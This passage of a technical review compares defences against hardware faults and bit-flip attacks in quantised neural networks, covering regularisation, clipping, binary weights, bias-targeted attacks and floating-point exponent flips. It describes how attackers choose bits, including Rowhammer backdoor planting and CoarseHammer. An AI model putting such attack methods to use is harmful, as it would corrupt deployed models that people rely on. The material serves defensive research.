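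Duddu and colleagues' comparison of L2 with L1 regularisation is more informative, because both penalise large weights. L1 penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. They tuned the strength of each penalty and got nearly the same clean accuracy on FashionMNIST, 88.52% with L2 and 88.96% with L1. With 60% of the weights at zero, the L2 network reached 81.66% and the L1 network 61.42%. With 68% of the hidden units dead, accuracy was 78.51% with L2 and 51.09% with L1.

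L2 regularisation favours sharing work among several weights, as the previous section showed. L1 regularisation does not, because two weights of 0.5 add as much to its penalty as one weight of 1. L1 also shrinks every weight at the same rate, however small the weight is, so many weights reach exactly zero and the rest must produce the answer. Some random faults hit weights that are already zero and have no effect, but each of the others removes a larger part of the output. Both penalties keep weights small, so the comparison supports the idea that L2 regularisation helps by spreading the work.

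### More weight decay under random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues tested weight decay as one of several alternatives to weight clipping, using an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier. With 1% of bits flipped at random, the best setting they found, a decay of 0.01, raised robust error from 32.05% to 37.58%. Robust error also rose when they added weight decay to a clipped network.

Stutz and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 even in the baseline, so the experiment compares ordinary decay with decay twenty times as strong. It does not test whether ordinary decay is better or worse than none.

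The increase in weight decay is quite large. At the initial learning rate and momentum, with no gradient to counteract it, ordinary decay would halve every weight in about seven passes through the training data, while the stronger decay would do so in about a third of one pass. The stronger decay also raised clean error, measured on intact hardware, from 4.22% to 5.80%, which accounts for 1.6 points of the 5.5-point rise in robust error. When only one bit in a thousand flipped, the stronger decay raised robust error from 5.54% to 7.26%, and nearly all of that rise came from the increase in clean error.

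The remaining difference at 1% is about four points. Stutz and colleagues averaged over 50 random error patterns, and the baseline's robust error had a standard deviation of 6 points between patterns, so its average is accurate to about one point. The choice of patterns is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. However, the standard deviation does not include variation between training runs. A second pair of networks might have given a smaller gap or none, so the safest conclusion is that stronger decay did not help.

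Other methods did help in the same test. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the robust error to 26.92%, and clipping the weights at 0.1 lowered it to 8.93%. Ren, however, found that dropout made the tiny networks more vulnerable.

### Weight decay in adversarially trained networks

An attacker can also fool a network by slightly altering its input, such as the pixels of an image. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on images altered in this way. In *Mind the Scaling Factors*, Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) found that this training makes networks more vulnerable to hardware bit flips, and proposed stronger weight decay as a remedy.

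Fasfous and colleagues ran 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers on an FPGA and flipped bits in the numbers entering its multipliers. These numbers were either weights or activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. The stored weights stayed intact, but flipping a bit in a weight on its way to the multiplier affects that multiplication just as a wrong stored weight would. They varied the rate of flips, the bit position and the share of multipliers affected, which gave 90 settings for each network, and ran 10,000 test images in each setting. They counted an answer as a failure if it differed from the same network's answer without faults.

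They then raised the weight decay for adversarial training 125-fold, from 0.0004 to 0.05. The failure rates in the table are averages over all settings of each kind.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Failures, flips in activations | Failures, flips in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 92.0% | 39% | 19% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial | 81.6% | 64% | 30% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial, strong decay | 77.7% | 47% | 33% |
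| ResNet-56 | Ordinary | 92.9% | 28% | 17% |
| ResNet-56 | Adversarial | 82.7% | 56% | 30% |
| ResNet-56 | Adversarial, strong decay | 83.4% | 42% | 31% |

The 25% improvement claimed in the abstract refers to flips in the activations of ResNet-56. Stronger weight decay did not improve tolerance to flips in the weights, which agrees with the result of Stutz and colleagues. ResNet-20 got slightly worse, and the change for ResNet-56 is small enough to be rounding.

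Fasfous and colleagues attribute the fragility to the quantisation ranges. In adversarially trained networks, the step between neighbouring values was up to seven times as large as in ordinary ones, so each flip caused a larger error. Strong weight decay brought the steps back to normal. If large steps were the main reason flipped weights did damage, the failure rate for weights should have fallen too. It didn't, perhaps because the weights shrank along with the step, as in the rescaling objection.

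Dangarikar and Merkel give another reason to doubt that quantisation ranges are the whole explanation. They set increasing numbers of weights to zero in adversarially and ordinarily trained digit classifiers with three convolutional layers. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. These networks used floating-point weights, so the error from zeroing a weight did not depend on a quantisation range. Adversarial training must therefore do some of its harm in another way. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that it produces decision boundaries that faults easily disturb. Narrower margins would also make a network fragile under either kind of fault, but neither study measured them.

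Dangarikar and Merkel kept weight decay at 0.0005 throughout, so their results don't show whether more or less of it would help. They did vary pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and retrains the network with the rest. Pruning made no consistent difference to fault tolerance, even though it leaves fewer weights to share the work, which could make a network more fragile. With 40% of the remaining weights at zero, average accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights, and 72% after pruning 80%. The large variation between runs could hide a real effect. The smallest weights may also have contributed so little that deleting them barely changed how the network shared its work.

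### Why the results differ

The table sets the comparisons of L2 strength side by side.

| Study | Fault | L2 strengths compared | Result with more L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | One parameter takes any wrong value | None and an unreported λ | 218 times fewer harmful cases |
| Duddu and colleagues | Half of the weights read as zero | None and an unreported λ | Accuracy 85% instead of 54% |
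| Ren | One flipped bit, worst case | None and 0.001 | No change |
| Stutz and colleagues | 1% of stored bits flip at random | 0.0005 and 0.01 | Robust error 38% instead of 32% |
| Fasfous and colleagues | Bits flip in weights during computation | 0.0004 and 0.05 | Failures 33% and 31% instead of 30% |

The type of fault can explain much of the conflict. In the linear model, L2 regularisation directly reduces the damage from zeroed weights, but it affects the damage from random bit errors only indirectly, through the largest weight. This fits with Duddu and colleagues finding a large gain and Stutz and colleagues not finding one. However, none of the five studies reports separate results for zeroed weights and bit errors on the same pair of networks, so this explanation is an inference.

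Penalty strength would explain the conflict just as well. The studies that found a benefit compared some L2 regularisation with none, while those that found harm or no benefit in large networks started from a normal amount and multiplied it by 20 or 125. A moderate penalty could help by spreading the computation more evenly across the network, while a very strong one could shrink the margins faster than it shrinks the errors. Comparing the values of λ can't settle this, because the same λ has different effects under different optimisers, learning rates and training times, and two of the studies don't report it.

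Some evidence suggests that excessive penalties reduce fault tolerance by narrowing the margins. Stutz and colleagues' network lost clean accuracy under strong decay, and so did Fasfous and colleagues' ResNet-20, whose weight-flip failures rose by three points. The ResNet-56 gained a little accuracy, and its failures hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues also trained a clipped network with label smoothing, which sets the target confidence at 90% instead of 100% and so removes the incentive for very wide margins. Its robust error at 1% bit errors was 29.40%, compared with 13.08% for the same clipping without label smoothing. These results do not cover the range between no decay and ordinary decay, where a benefit would be most likely.

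The ratio of the largest weight to a typical one may be what connects weight decay to bit errors. Stutz and colleagues confirmed that scale alone is not important by multiplying a clipped network's weights until the largest was as big as in the unclipped network. Its robust error at 1% bit errors was 9.20%, almost the same as the 8.93% before. (The paper's figure for the same network at the lower rate of 0.1% is 78.47%, presumably a misprint, since fewer errors should not do more damage.)

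Stutz and colleagues also measured how evenly a network uses its weights, by adding up the absolute weights and dividing by the largest one. Fifty weights of 0.1 score 50, and adding a single weight of 1 reduces the score to 6. Clipping raised the score, but they do not report the score for the network with extra weight decay.

Weight decay could raise or lower this score. It discourages outliers, but strong decay can also push less useful weights towards zero while weights that greatly reduce the loss stay fairly large. Fasfous and colleagues note that more weights approach zero under strong decay and that small networks are harmed most.

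Suppose that decay reduces a layer's largest weight from 0.5 to 0.3 and its typical weight from 0.05 to 0.01. Flipping the highest bit then changes a weight by 0.3 instead of 0.5, but this is 30 times the typical weight instead of 10 times. The error from zeroing a weight does not depend on the quantisation range, so the same network could be more tolerant of zeroed weights and less tolerant of bit errors than before. This hypothesis would reconcile the results of Duddu and colleagues with those of Stutz and colleagues, but nobody in these studies tested it.

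If the hypothesis is right, the conflict should be milder in networks where fewer weights share a quantisation range. In the format that *SANAI* (2026) describes, each output channel's range depends on the largest weight in that channel. An outlier therefore increases the damage from flips only in its own channel, whereas in Stutz and colleagues' networks it did so throughout the layer.

The studies also differ in normalisation, which may matter as much as the other differences. Stutz and colleagues used group normalisation, and Fasfous and colleagues used batch normalisation. Both methods rescale the values inside a network to a standard spread, so halving all the weights that feed into such a step leaves the network's output unchanged. Training can then reduce the L2 penalty just by shrinking those weights, without distributing the computation better. The argument that L2 regularisation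 favours wide margins from small weights therefore does not apply to these layers.

The AES network has no normalisation, and neither Duddu and colleagues nor Ren mentions any in their fully connected networks. So in the studies that found a benefit, rescaling the weights alone could not satisfy the penalty. Clipping still works in normalised networks, probably because weights that keep growing during training collect near the limit, which makes their magnitudes more even, whatever their overall scale.

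The type of normalisation can affect fault tolerance far more than the extra decay did. When Stutz and colleagues replaced group normalisation with batch normalisation in their unclipped network, the robust error at 0.5% bit errors rose from 11.28% to 52.52%. Most of the increase came from averages that batch normalisation had stored during training, which no longer matched the activations of the faulty network. When the network computed fresh averages from the test images, the error fell to 9.63%. Fasfous and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 with no normalisation failed about twice as often as one with batch normalisation.

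*From Arithmetic to Logic* identifies further sources of sensitivity to bit errors, including the number of inputs to each unit, the share of weights that are zero, and the depth of the network. The five studies differ in most of these. Separating the explanations would require training one architecture, with and without normalisation, several times at each of a range of λ values starting at zero. Each network would then be tested separately with zeroed weights and with random bit errors. If L2 regularisation helped against zeroed weights but not against bit errors at the same λ, the type of fault would be the main reason for the conflict. If it helped against both up to some moderate λ and then did harm, the reason would be the strength of the penalty.

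## Do bounded weights help when the attacker chooses which bits to flip?

Weight clipping raises the number of chosen bit flips an attacker needs, but it doesn't prevent the attack. On CIFAR-10, 160 chosen flips reduce an unprotected classifier to chance accuracy, while a clipped one still gets about 80% of images right. At 640 flips, the clipped classifier is also close to chance. These figures depend on how well the attacker searches for damaging flips, and some defences that looked strong in 2020 lost much of their advantage when researchers tried better attacks.

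### Why chosen flips do more damage

The attacker knows the network and looks for the set of flips that solves this problem:

maximise the loss on a batch of images, with at most ε flipped bits in total and at most one in any weight.

Random flips partly cancel out. If each of n random flips raises or lowers a margin by e, their total effect is typically about √n·e. An attacker can choose flips that all lower the margin, for a total of n·e. With 320 flips, that is 320e instead of about 18e. The attacker can also flip the highest bit of an 8-bit weight every time, while random flips hit it about one time in eight.

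Some weights also matter far more than others. *SANAI* estimates the damage an attacker could do through each weight in a ResNet-18, and finds it concentrated in the top 1% of weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that 100 random flips reduced their ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 1%, while 13 chosen flips destroyed its accuracy.

The gap between random and chosen flips is just as wide in a clipped network. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Stutz and colleagues has about 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits. With weights clipped at 0.05, its robust error is 7.18% when 1% of the bits (about 440,000) flip at random, and 60.76% when an attacker chooses 320 bits to flip.

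### Clipping under a gradient-based attack

Stutz and colleagues built an attack that solves the attacker's problem approximately. It starts from a random set of flips and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to find how the loss responds to each weight, moves a floating-point copy of the weights a step in the direction that raises the loss, and converts the copy back to integers. To stay within the budget, it then keeps only the changes to the ε weights that have moved furthest and, in each of these, flips only the highest bit that changed.

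The attack was run 80 times on each network with different starting points and settings, and the reported robust error is the highest from those runs. Some runs were untargeted, while others were designed to make the network assign every image to one fixed class. Some runs could change any weight, and others could change only weights in the first convolutional layer or the last layer. The attacker used 100 test images to find the flips, and robust error was measured on 9,000 others.

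The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent. All the clipped networks have a limit of 0.05.

| Training | Clean error | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.89 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| Clipping | 5.34 | 20.48 | 60.76 | 79.12 | 83.93 |
| Clipping and random bit error training | 5.42 | 14.66 | 33.86 | 54.24 | 80.36 |
| Clipping and adversarial bit error training | 5.54 | 15.20 | 26.22 | 55.06 | 77.43 |

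Clipping alone greatly reduces the robust error at 160 flips and raises the clean error by half a point, but the robust error triples when the number of flips doubles to 320. Clipping works much less well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it helps when the attacker flips few bits but fails as the number grows. The clipping limit was 0.05 on MNIST and 0.1 on TinyImageNet.

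| Dataset | Training | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No clipping | 91.08 | 91.08 | 91.08 | 91.08 |
| MNIST | Clipping | 85.09 | 88.81 | 90.11 | 90.26 |
| MNIST | Clipping and random bit error training | 10.13 | 69.90 | 81.16 | 81.94 |
| MNIST | Clipping and adversarial bit error training | 11.58 | 28.34 | 41.66 | 71.16 |
| TinyImageNet | No clipping | 99.70 | 99.78 | 99.78 | 99.78 |
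| TinyImageNet | Clipping | 54.47 | 82.94 | 96.37 | 99.47 |
| TinyImageNet | Clipping and random bit error training | 58.11 | 76.74 | 99.94 | 99.51 |
| TinyImageNet | Clipping and adversarial bit error training | 52.91 | 61.06 | 97.73 | 99.58 |

The MNIST result is surprising because the task is easy and the clipped network has a clean error of only 0.38%, yet 80 flips are enough to ruin it. Stutz and colleagues suspect the architecture. The first convolutional layer is especially vulnerable, and it holds a larger share of the weights in their CIFAR-10 network. MNIST images have one colour channel instead of three, so each filter in that layer has a third as many weights to share the computation. This cannot be the whole explanation, since TinyImageNet images also have three channels and clipping fails there by 240 flips. The looser limit on the weights and the narrower margins of a 200-class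 task may also have contributed there.

### How the choice of attack changes the result

Stutz and colleagues also ran the 2019 bit-flip attack on their CIFAR-10 networks. The table compares the robust error, in percent, under that attack and under different versions of their own, all with a budget of 320 flips.

| Attack | No clipping | Clipping | Clipping and adversarial bit error training |
|---|---|---|---|
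| 2019 bit-flip attack | 89.01 | 24.96 | 15.53 |
| Gradient attack, untargeted, any weight | 8.54 | 24.04 | 10.01 |
| Gradient attack, targeted, any weight | 91.18 | 35.20 | 20.20 |
| Gradient attack, last layer only | 91.18 | 35.86 | 26.22 |
| Gradient attack, first convolutional layer only | 89.06 | 60.76 | 12.33 |

Testing with only the 2019 attack would suggest that the clipped network keeps three-quarters of its answers correct under attack. The untargeted gradient attack on any weight barely affects the unprotected network, so testing with only that attack would absurdly suggest that clipping makes a network more vulnerable. The targeted gradient attack on any weight does more damage than the 2019 attack to all three networks, but attacks on a single layer cause the highest errors in the two clipped networks.

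The last row also shows that the searches fall well short of the worst case. An attacker who can change any weight could choose to change only those in the first convolutional layer, so a perfect search over all weights would raise the clipped network's error to at least the 60.76% in that row. The searches over all weights reached only 24.04% and 35.20%. A perfect search would also never do less damage with a larger budget, but on TinyImageNet one robust error falls from 99.94% at 240 flips to 99.51% at 320. Even the highest error in the table is therefore only a lower bound on the error that 320 flips can cause.

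An attacker who only wants to ruin a ten-class network's accuracy can often do so most easily with a targeted attack that forces every image into one class, since always giving the same answer is right only 10% of the time. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced a targeted version of the bit-flip attack, which selects the bits whose flips most increase the chosen class's score. This attack brought an 8-bit ResNet-20 down to 10% accuracy with about 5 flips, while the untargeted search needed 28. More than 90% of its flips were in the last layer. Fully protecting that layer did not stop the attack, which then needed at most about 30 extra flips in other layers.

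The type of normalisation also makes a large difference. When Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped network with batch normalisation instead of their usual group normalisation, the 2019 attack raised its robust error to 89.48% with 160 flips, compared with 14.84% for group normalisation. Even the unclipped network with group normalisation did better, at 34.42%. The attack did not change batch normalisation's scale and bias parameters, so the damage came through the other weights. The averages that batch normalisation stores during training were the main problem under random bit errors, and may be here as well.

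### Training on the attacker's flips

Adversarial bit error training prepares the network for chosen flips by running a short attack at every training step. It looks for weights w that minimise the loss after the worst flips the attack can find:

minimise over w: the average over images of [maximum over allowed flips of the loss].

Stutz and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with ten rounds of their gradient attack. The update then combines the losses on the intact and the attacked weights, as in random bit error training. The loss on the attacked weights can be ten or a hundred times larger than normal, so they limit the size of the gradients and start the attacks only after the network has learned something. Training is still very sensitive to the attack's settings.

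At 320 flips on CIFAR-10, this training reduces the robust error from 60.76% with clipping alone to 26.22%. Most of the improvement comes from making the first convolutional layer less vulnerable. Attacking only that layer now causes a robust error of 12.33%, and the last layer is now the most vulnerable.

Random bit error training achieves most of the same improvement, with 33.86%. It is slightly better than adversarial training at 160 and 480 flips and slightly worse at 640, so the evidence for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the result at 320 flips. Each result comes from a single network, and a second training run could change differences of one to three points. On MNIST, adversarial training has a much clearer advantage, with 28.34% against 69.90% for random bit error training at 160 flips. Training against targeted attacks, with a random target class at each step,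 reduced the 28.34% further to 19.44%.

Training with random bit flips also helps protect a network against flips chosen by an attacker. This is surprising because training on images with random noise does not generally protect a classifier against images that an attacker has altered. Stutz and colleagues point to the number of flips. Their random training on CIFAR-10 flips 2% of the bits, or about 880,000 per step, including 110,000 in the highest bits, while the attacker can flip at most 640. A network that tolerates so many large random errors has to spread its work across many weights, which also limits the damage that a few hundred chosen flips can do.

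On CIFAR-10, a larger attack budget during training did not protect against larger attacks. Stutz and colleagues found that training became too difficult with more than 160 adversarial flips per step. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training reduced the robust error at 160 flips from 82.94% to 61.06%, but no method left a usable network at 240 flips or more.

### Forcing weights towards two values

Clipping limits the largest weight, but other weights can still be much smaller. In an 8-bit layer, one flip can change a small weight by many times its own size. Binary weights in a layer all have the same magnitude. Each is either +a or −a and takes one bit to store, so a flip changes it by 2a, twice its magnitude.

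*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed binary weights as a defence, along with a milder version called piecewise clustering. Piecewise clustering keeps the 8-bit format but adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls the positive weights in each layer towards one value and the negative weights towards another. L2 regularisation penalises a weight's distance from zero, whereas this penalty depends on its distance from the centre of its group, so it makes the weights in each group more alike without necessarily shrinking them.

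He and colleagues report that the 2019 attack needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a defended ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11, another image classifier. Later measurements were less favourable. In the *T-BFA* tests, Rakin and colleagues ran three targeted attacks on ResNet-20. One makes the network assign all images to a single class. Another makes it assign images from one class to a different class, and the third, a stealthy attack, does the same while trying to keep the other classes correct. The last three columns give the average number of flips.

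| ResNet-20 weights | Clean accuracy | All images to one class | One class to another | One class to another, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.90% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit with piecewise clustering | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

Piecewise clustering offers almost no protection against the attack that sends all images to one class. Binary weights still require 35 flips, about seven times as many as 8-bit weights, but Rakin and colleagues point out that this is a realistic number for Rowhammer. They used Rowhammer on a real computer to flip two bits of an 8-bit ResNet-20, which sent 89% of images to one class.

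Stutz and colleagues say the targeted attack reduced the number of flips for a binary network from 541 to 35. This probably overstates the effect of the better attack, because the two figures seem to come from networks of different sizes. The 541 matches the ResNet-20 result of He and colleagues, since 19.3 times 28 is about 540. Stutz and colleagues give that network 4.3 million weights, while the ResNet-20 in *T-BFA* has 0.27 million. Making every layer four times as wide would produce this 16-fold difference. For an ordinary ResNet-20 with binary weights, Rakin and colleagues report 89 flips under the untargeted attack in the published version of *RA-BNN* (2025). Compared with that figure, the targeted attack would have reduced the number of flips by a factor of about two and a half instead of fifteen.

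The benefit varied widely across the other networks the same group tested. Binary weights raised the number of flips needed from 17 to 157 for ResNet-18, but only from 34 to 48 for a small VGG network. They also reduced clean accuracy by about 3.7 points for ResNet-20, but by almost nothing for the much larger ResNet-18. This pattern is consistent with the need for spare capacity, because a network with more weights can tolerate less precision in each one.

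Two bits per weight may be a better compromise for small networks. In one test, it took 37.6 flips to make a 2-bit ResNet-20 assign every image to a single target class, about the same as for the binary network. The 2-bit network's clean accuracy was 90.3%. A 4-bit version took only 4.4 flips and an 8-bit version 6.0, so the benefit appears only at very low precision.

Piecewise clustering gave similar results against other attacks. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports that clustering raised the number of flips for every attack tested, and that the increase was larger than the one from making the network twice as wide. Clustering also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%. In the follow-up, *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), the attack still succeeded every time despite clustering.

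*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attempt to plant a backdoor in a ResNet-32 trained with clustering. The trigger worked on 98.49% of inputs, but the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell to 9.9%. Clustering did not protect the network, although a drop this large makes the backdoor easy to notice.

Binary weights did stop that attack, but because they take up less memory, not because of their magnitude. The attacker could flip at most one bit in each 4,096-byte page of memory. A binary network occupies an eighth as many pages as an 8-bit one, so it allows an eighth as many flips. An ordinary ResNet-20 with binary weights would fit in about nine pages, too few for the targeted attack's 35 flips. However, the limit of one flip per page does not hold for all memory. When Rakin and colleagues attacked a MobileNet-V2 with Rowhammer, two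 of their eleven flips were in the same page.

### Binary activations

RA-BNN makes the activations binary as well as the weights, except for the input image and the input to the last layer. Rakin and colleagues found that this made ResNet-20 about twelve times as resistant to the untargeted bit-flip attack as binary weights alone, but reduced clean accuracy to 82.33%. To recover accuracy, they widened the network early in training, using a trainable on-off switch for each possible output channel to determine whether to add it. They then fixed the width and trained the wider network again.

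The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for untargeted attacks. They stopped each attack at 5,000 flips.

| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Flips to reach guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit weights | 92.70% | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| ResNet-20 | Binary weights and activations | 82.33% | 1,080 |
| ResNet-20 | RA-BNN | 90.18% | 1,150 |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit weights | 93.74% | 17 |
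| ResNet-18 | Binary weights | 93.70% | 157 |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights and activations | 91.10% | 666 |
| ResNet-18 | RA-BNN | 92.92% | More than 5,000 (39.90% accuracy left) |
| Small VGG | 8-bit weights | 93.47% | 34 |
| Small VGG | Binary weights | 92.30% | 48 |
| Small VGG | Binary weights and activations | 88.75% | 1,969 |
| Small VGG | RA-BNN | 91.75% | More than 5,000 (80.39% accuracy left) |

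For ResNet-20, nearly all the protection comes from the binary activations. Widening the network to about seven times the size of the binary version raised the number of flips the attack needed only from 1,080 to 1,150, though it recovered almost eight points of accuracy. Larger networks gained much more protection from widening. On ImageNet, RA-BNN's accuracy falls from 60.9% to 37.1% after 5,000 flips, while the 8-bit network has a clean accuracy of 69.1%.

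RA-BNN's ResNet-18 loses more than half its accuracy within the limit of 5,000 bit flips that Rakin and colleagues set, and a targeted attack makes it no more accurate than random guessing after 4,230 flips, yet they say that RA-BNN completely defeats the bit-flip attack. They chose 5,000 because an earlier Rowhammer attack on specially protected memory took 95 hours to flip 91 bits, so 5,000 would take about seven months. But in their own attack on MobileNet-V2, the hammering took less than 30 seconds once they had mapped the weak memory cells. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about four hours, if the memory had enough weak cells in the right places.

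More seriously, the attack may not work properly on these networks. It uses gradients to rank bits, but a binary activation is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker has to use an approximate gradient, as training does, and may choose worse bits. Some of the twelvefold gain could then reflect a poorer search instead of a sturdier network. The search did miss a better solution on ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations. The targeted attack reduced the network to guessing with 493 flips, but the untargeted attack needed 666, even though it could have used the same 493. Testing with an attack that does not rely on gradients would help settle the question.

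RA-BNN still has the highest flip counts of the defences here, but clipping has been tested against a stronger attack. Stutz and colleagues' 8-bit network, trained with clipping and random bit errors, has a clean error of 5.42%. The 2019 attack needed 2,253 flips on average to raise its robust error above 90%, while their own stronger attack raised the error to 80.36% with 640 flips. Until RA-BNN is tested as thoroughly, its flip counts are best compared with the 2,253 figure.

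### Attacks on biases

All these defences assume that the attacker flips bits in the weights. Quantised networks usually keep a few small groups of parameters in a wider format, such as 32-bit biases in image classifiers and normalisation weights in language models. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that these parameters are easier targets. A bias is added to every output of its channel, so flipping one of its high bits can push the whole channel to its maximum or minimum for every input.

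In six image classifiers, flipping a single random bit in a typical group of biases produced a squared change in the logits 65 to 12,000 times as large as flipping one in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, one random flip in the high-precision parameters reduced accuracy by a median of 75 points, while one in the 8-bit weights did not change median accuracy.

Their attack, CoarseHammer, uses this difference. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights, and can use a flip of any bit in the chosen parameters. In simulations with ideally placed faults, it reduced six image classifiers and four language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. The successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips. The attack also worked at other weight bit widths, so narrower weights alone do not protect a network whose biases stay wide.

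CoarseHammer is also much more practical because it can use any bit in the parameters it targets. In simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million can flip, an attacker had about a 0.3% chance of being able to flip a particular bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of flipping some bit in the targeted parameters. Three earlier attacks that depend on exact bits never succeeded on this memory, while CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs. On a real computer whose memory has Rowhammer protection, it typically reduced all four language models to chance accuracy on a multiple-choice test and cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96% to 21%.

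This is consistent with the results for clipping, because Stutz and colleagues store biases in 8 bits and clip them too. But TensorFlow Lite stores biases as 32-bit integers, and PyTorch keeps the biases of quantised operations in floating point. A network with clipped weights could therefore withstand hundreds of flips in a test that stores every parameter in 8 bits, but fail after a few once either library has converted it for use.

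## Which faults do these defences leave uncovered?

L2 regularisation and weight clipping limit the size of weights during training, but not the values those weights can take after a fault. Fixed-point storage keeps even a corrupted weight within the quantisation range, but in floating-point storage a single bit flip can turn a small weight into an enormous one. The defences also don't protect inputs or activations from faults, and no published experiment appears to have tested either defence on a large language model under bit flips.

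### Floating-point weights

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If E is the whole number that the exponent bits represent, the value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127).

The weight 0.05 is 1.6 × 2^−5, so its stored exponent E is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to E, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2^123, or about 1.7 × 10^37. If training had made the weight ten times smaller, the result would be about 1.7 × 10^36, which would do just as much harm because either number is far larger than everything else in the sum.

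The table shows how flipping the most harmful bit changes 0.05 in four number formats. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format.

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit fixed point, q_max = 0.1 | 0 | about −0.05 |
| 16-bit floating point | 5 | about 3,300 |
| Bfloat16 | 8 | about 1.7 × 10^37 |
| 32-bit floating point | 8 | about 1.7 × 10^37 |

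*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds a similar order in language models when faults occur in the computation rather than in stored weights. Models recovered best with quantised integers, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Bfloat16 probably comes last because half of its bits are exponent bits, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format.

Regularisation leaves almost every weight exposed to this kind of jump. Any weight smaller than 2 in absolute value has a zero in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit enlarges the weight. *From Quarter to All* (2025) examines four language models stored in 16-bit floating point and finds that almost no weights have a one in this bit, which it attributes to weight decay and normalisation. Larger weights would be no safer, because a weight of 2 has a one in the highest exponent bit but zeros in the bits below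 it, and flipping some of those also multiplies the weight by tens of thousands or more.

### Saturating functions

Two remedies from November 2024 limit the damage when the chip reads a weight. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) pass every weight through a function that levels off for large values. For example, the network trains with tanh(w) in place of w, while the memory holds w. If a fault changes w to 1.7 × 10^37, the chip reads that value and applies tanh, which turns it into 1. Softsign, defined as w/(1 + |w|), also keeps the result between −1 and 1, but approaches the limits more slowly.

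The functions were tested with one stored bit in 100,000 flipped at random. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch. For ImageNet, a pretrained network was fine-tuned with tanh for five passes through the data.

| Network | Format | Function | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit floating point | None | 92.34% | 38.61% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit floating point | Softsign | 92.50% | 90.64% |
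| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit fixed point | None | 91.08% | 60.12% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit fixed point | Softsign | 91.21% | 89.68% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 32-bit floating point | None | 69.76% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 32-bit floating point | Tanh | 70.33% | 67.26% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8-bit fixed point | None | 66.87% | 48.04% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8-bit fixed point | Tanh | 67.05% | 62.58% |

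Every ResNet-20 was trained with a weight decay of 0.001, including those without a saturating function. Ordinary L2 regularisation therefore did not keep the floating-point network working, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little, because no network was trained without it.

The functions protect a network only at fairly low fault rates. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, none of them kept ResNet-20 usable, and ResNet-18 lost more than half its accuracy. A limit of 1 is loose for a typical weight, since a weight of 0.05 that becomes 1 is still twenty times too large. The clipped 8-bit classifiers of Stutz and colleagues tolerated one flipped bit in 100, though with a different architecture.

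Tanh also fails to repair a value that has been corrupted to "not a number" (NaN). A stored weight between 1 and 2 has E = 127, and flipping its highest exponent bit gives 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. Tanh turns infinity into 1 but returns NaN unchanged, and the NaN then spreads through the rest of the computation. If all stored weights are smaller than 1, no single flip can produce E = 255. Bounded weights could therefore be useful in floating point alongside a saturating function, even though they are not enough on their own.

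The defence requires one function call for each weight the chip reads, plus the training. Clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10. It rose by 0.57 points for the 32-bit ImageNet network, but the five extra training passes, which the unprotected network did not get, could explain the gain.

### Scaling the weights before storage

In the other remedy, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply all the weights in a layer by a constant c before storing them and divide by c after reading them. An error of e in the stored number becomes an error of e/c in the weight. They choose

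c = t / (largest absolute weight in the layer),

so that the largest stored number equals a target t.

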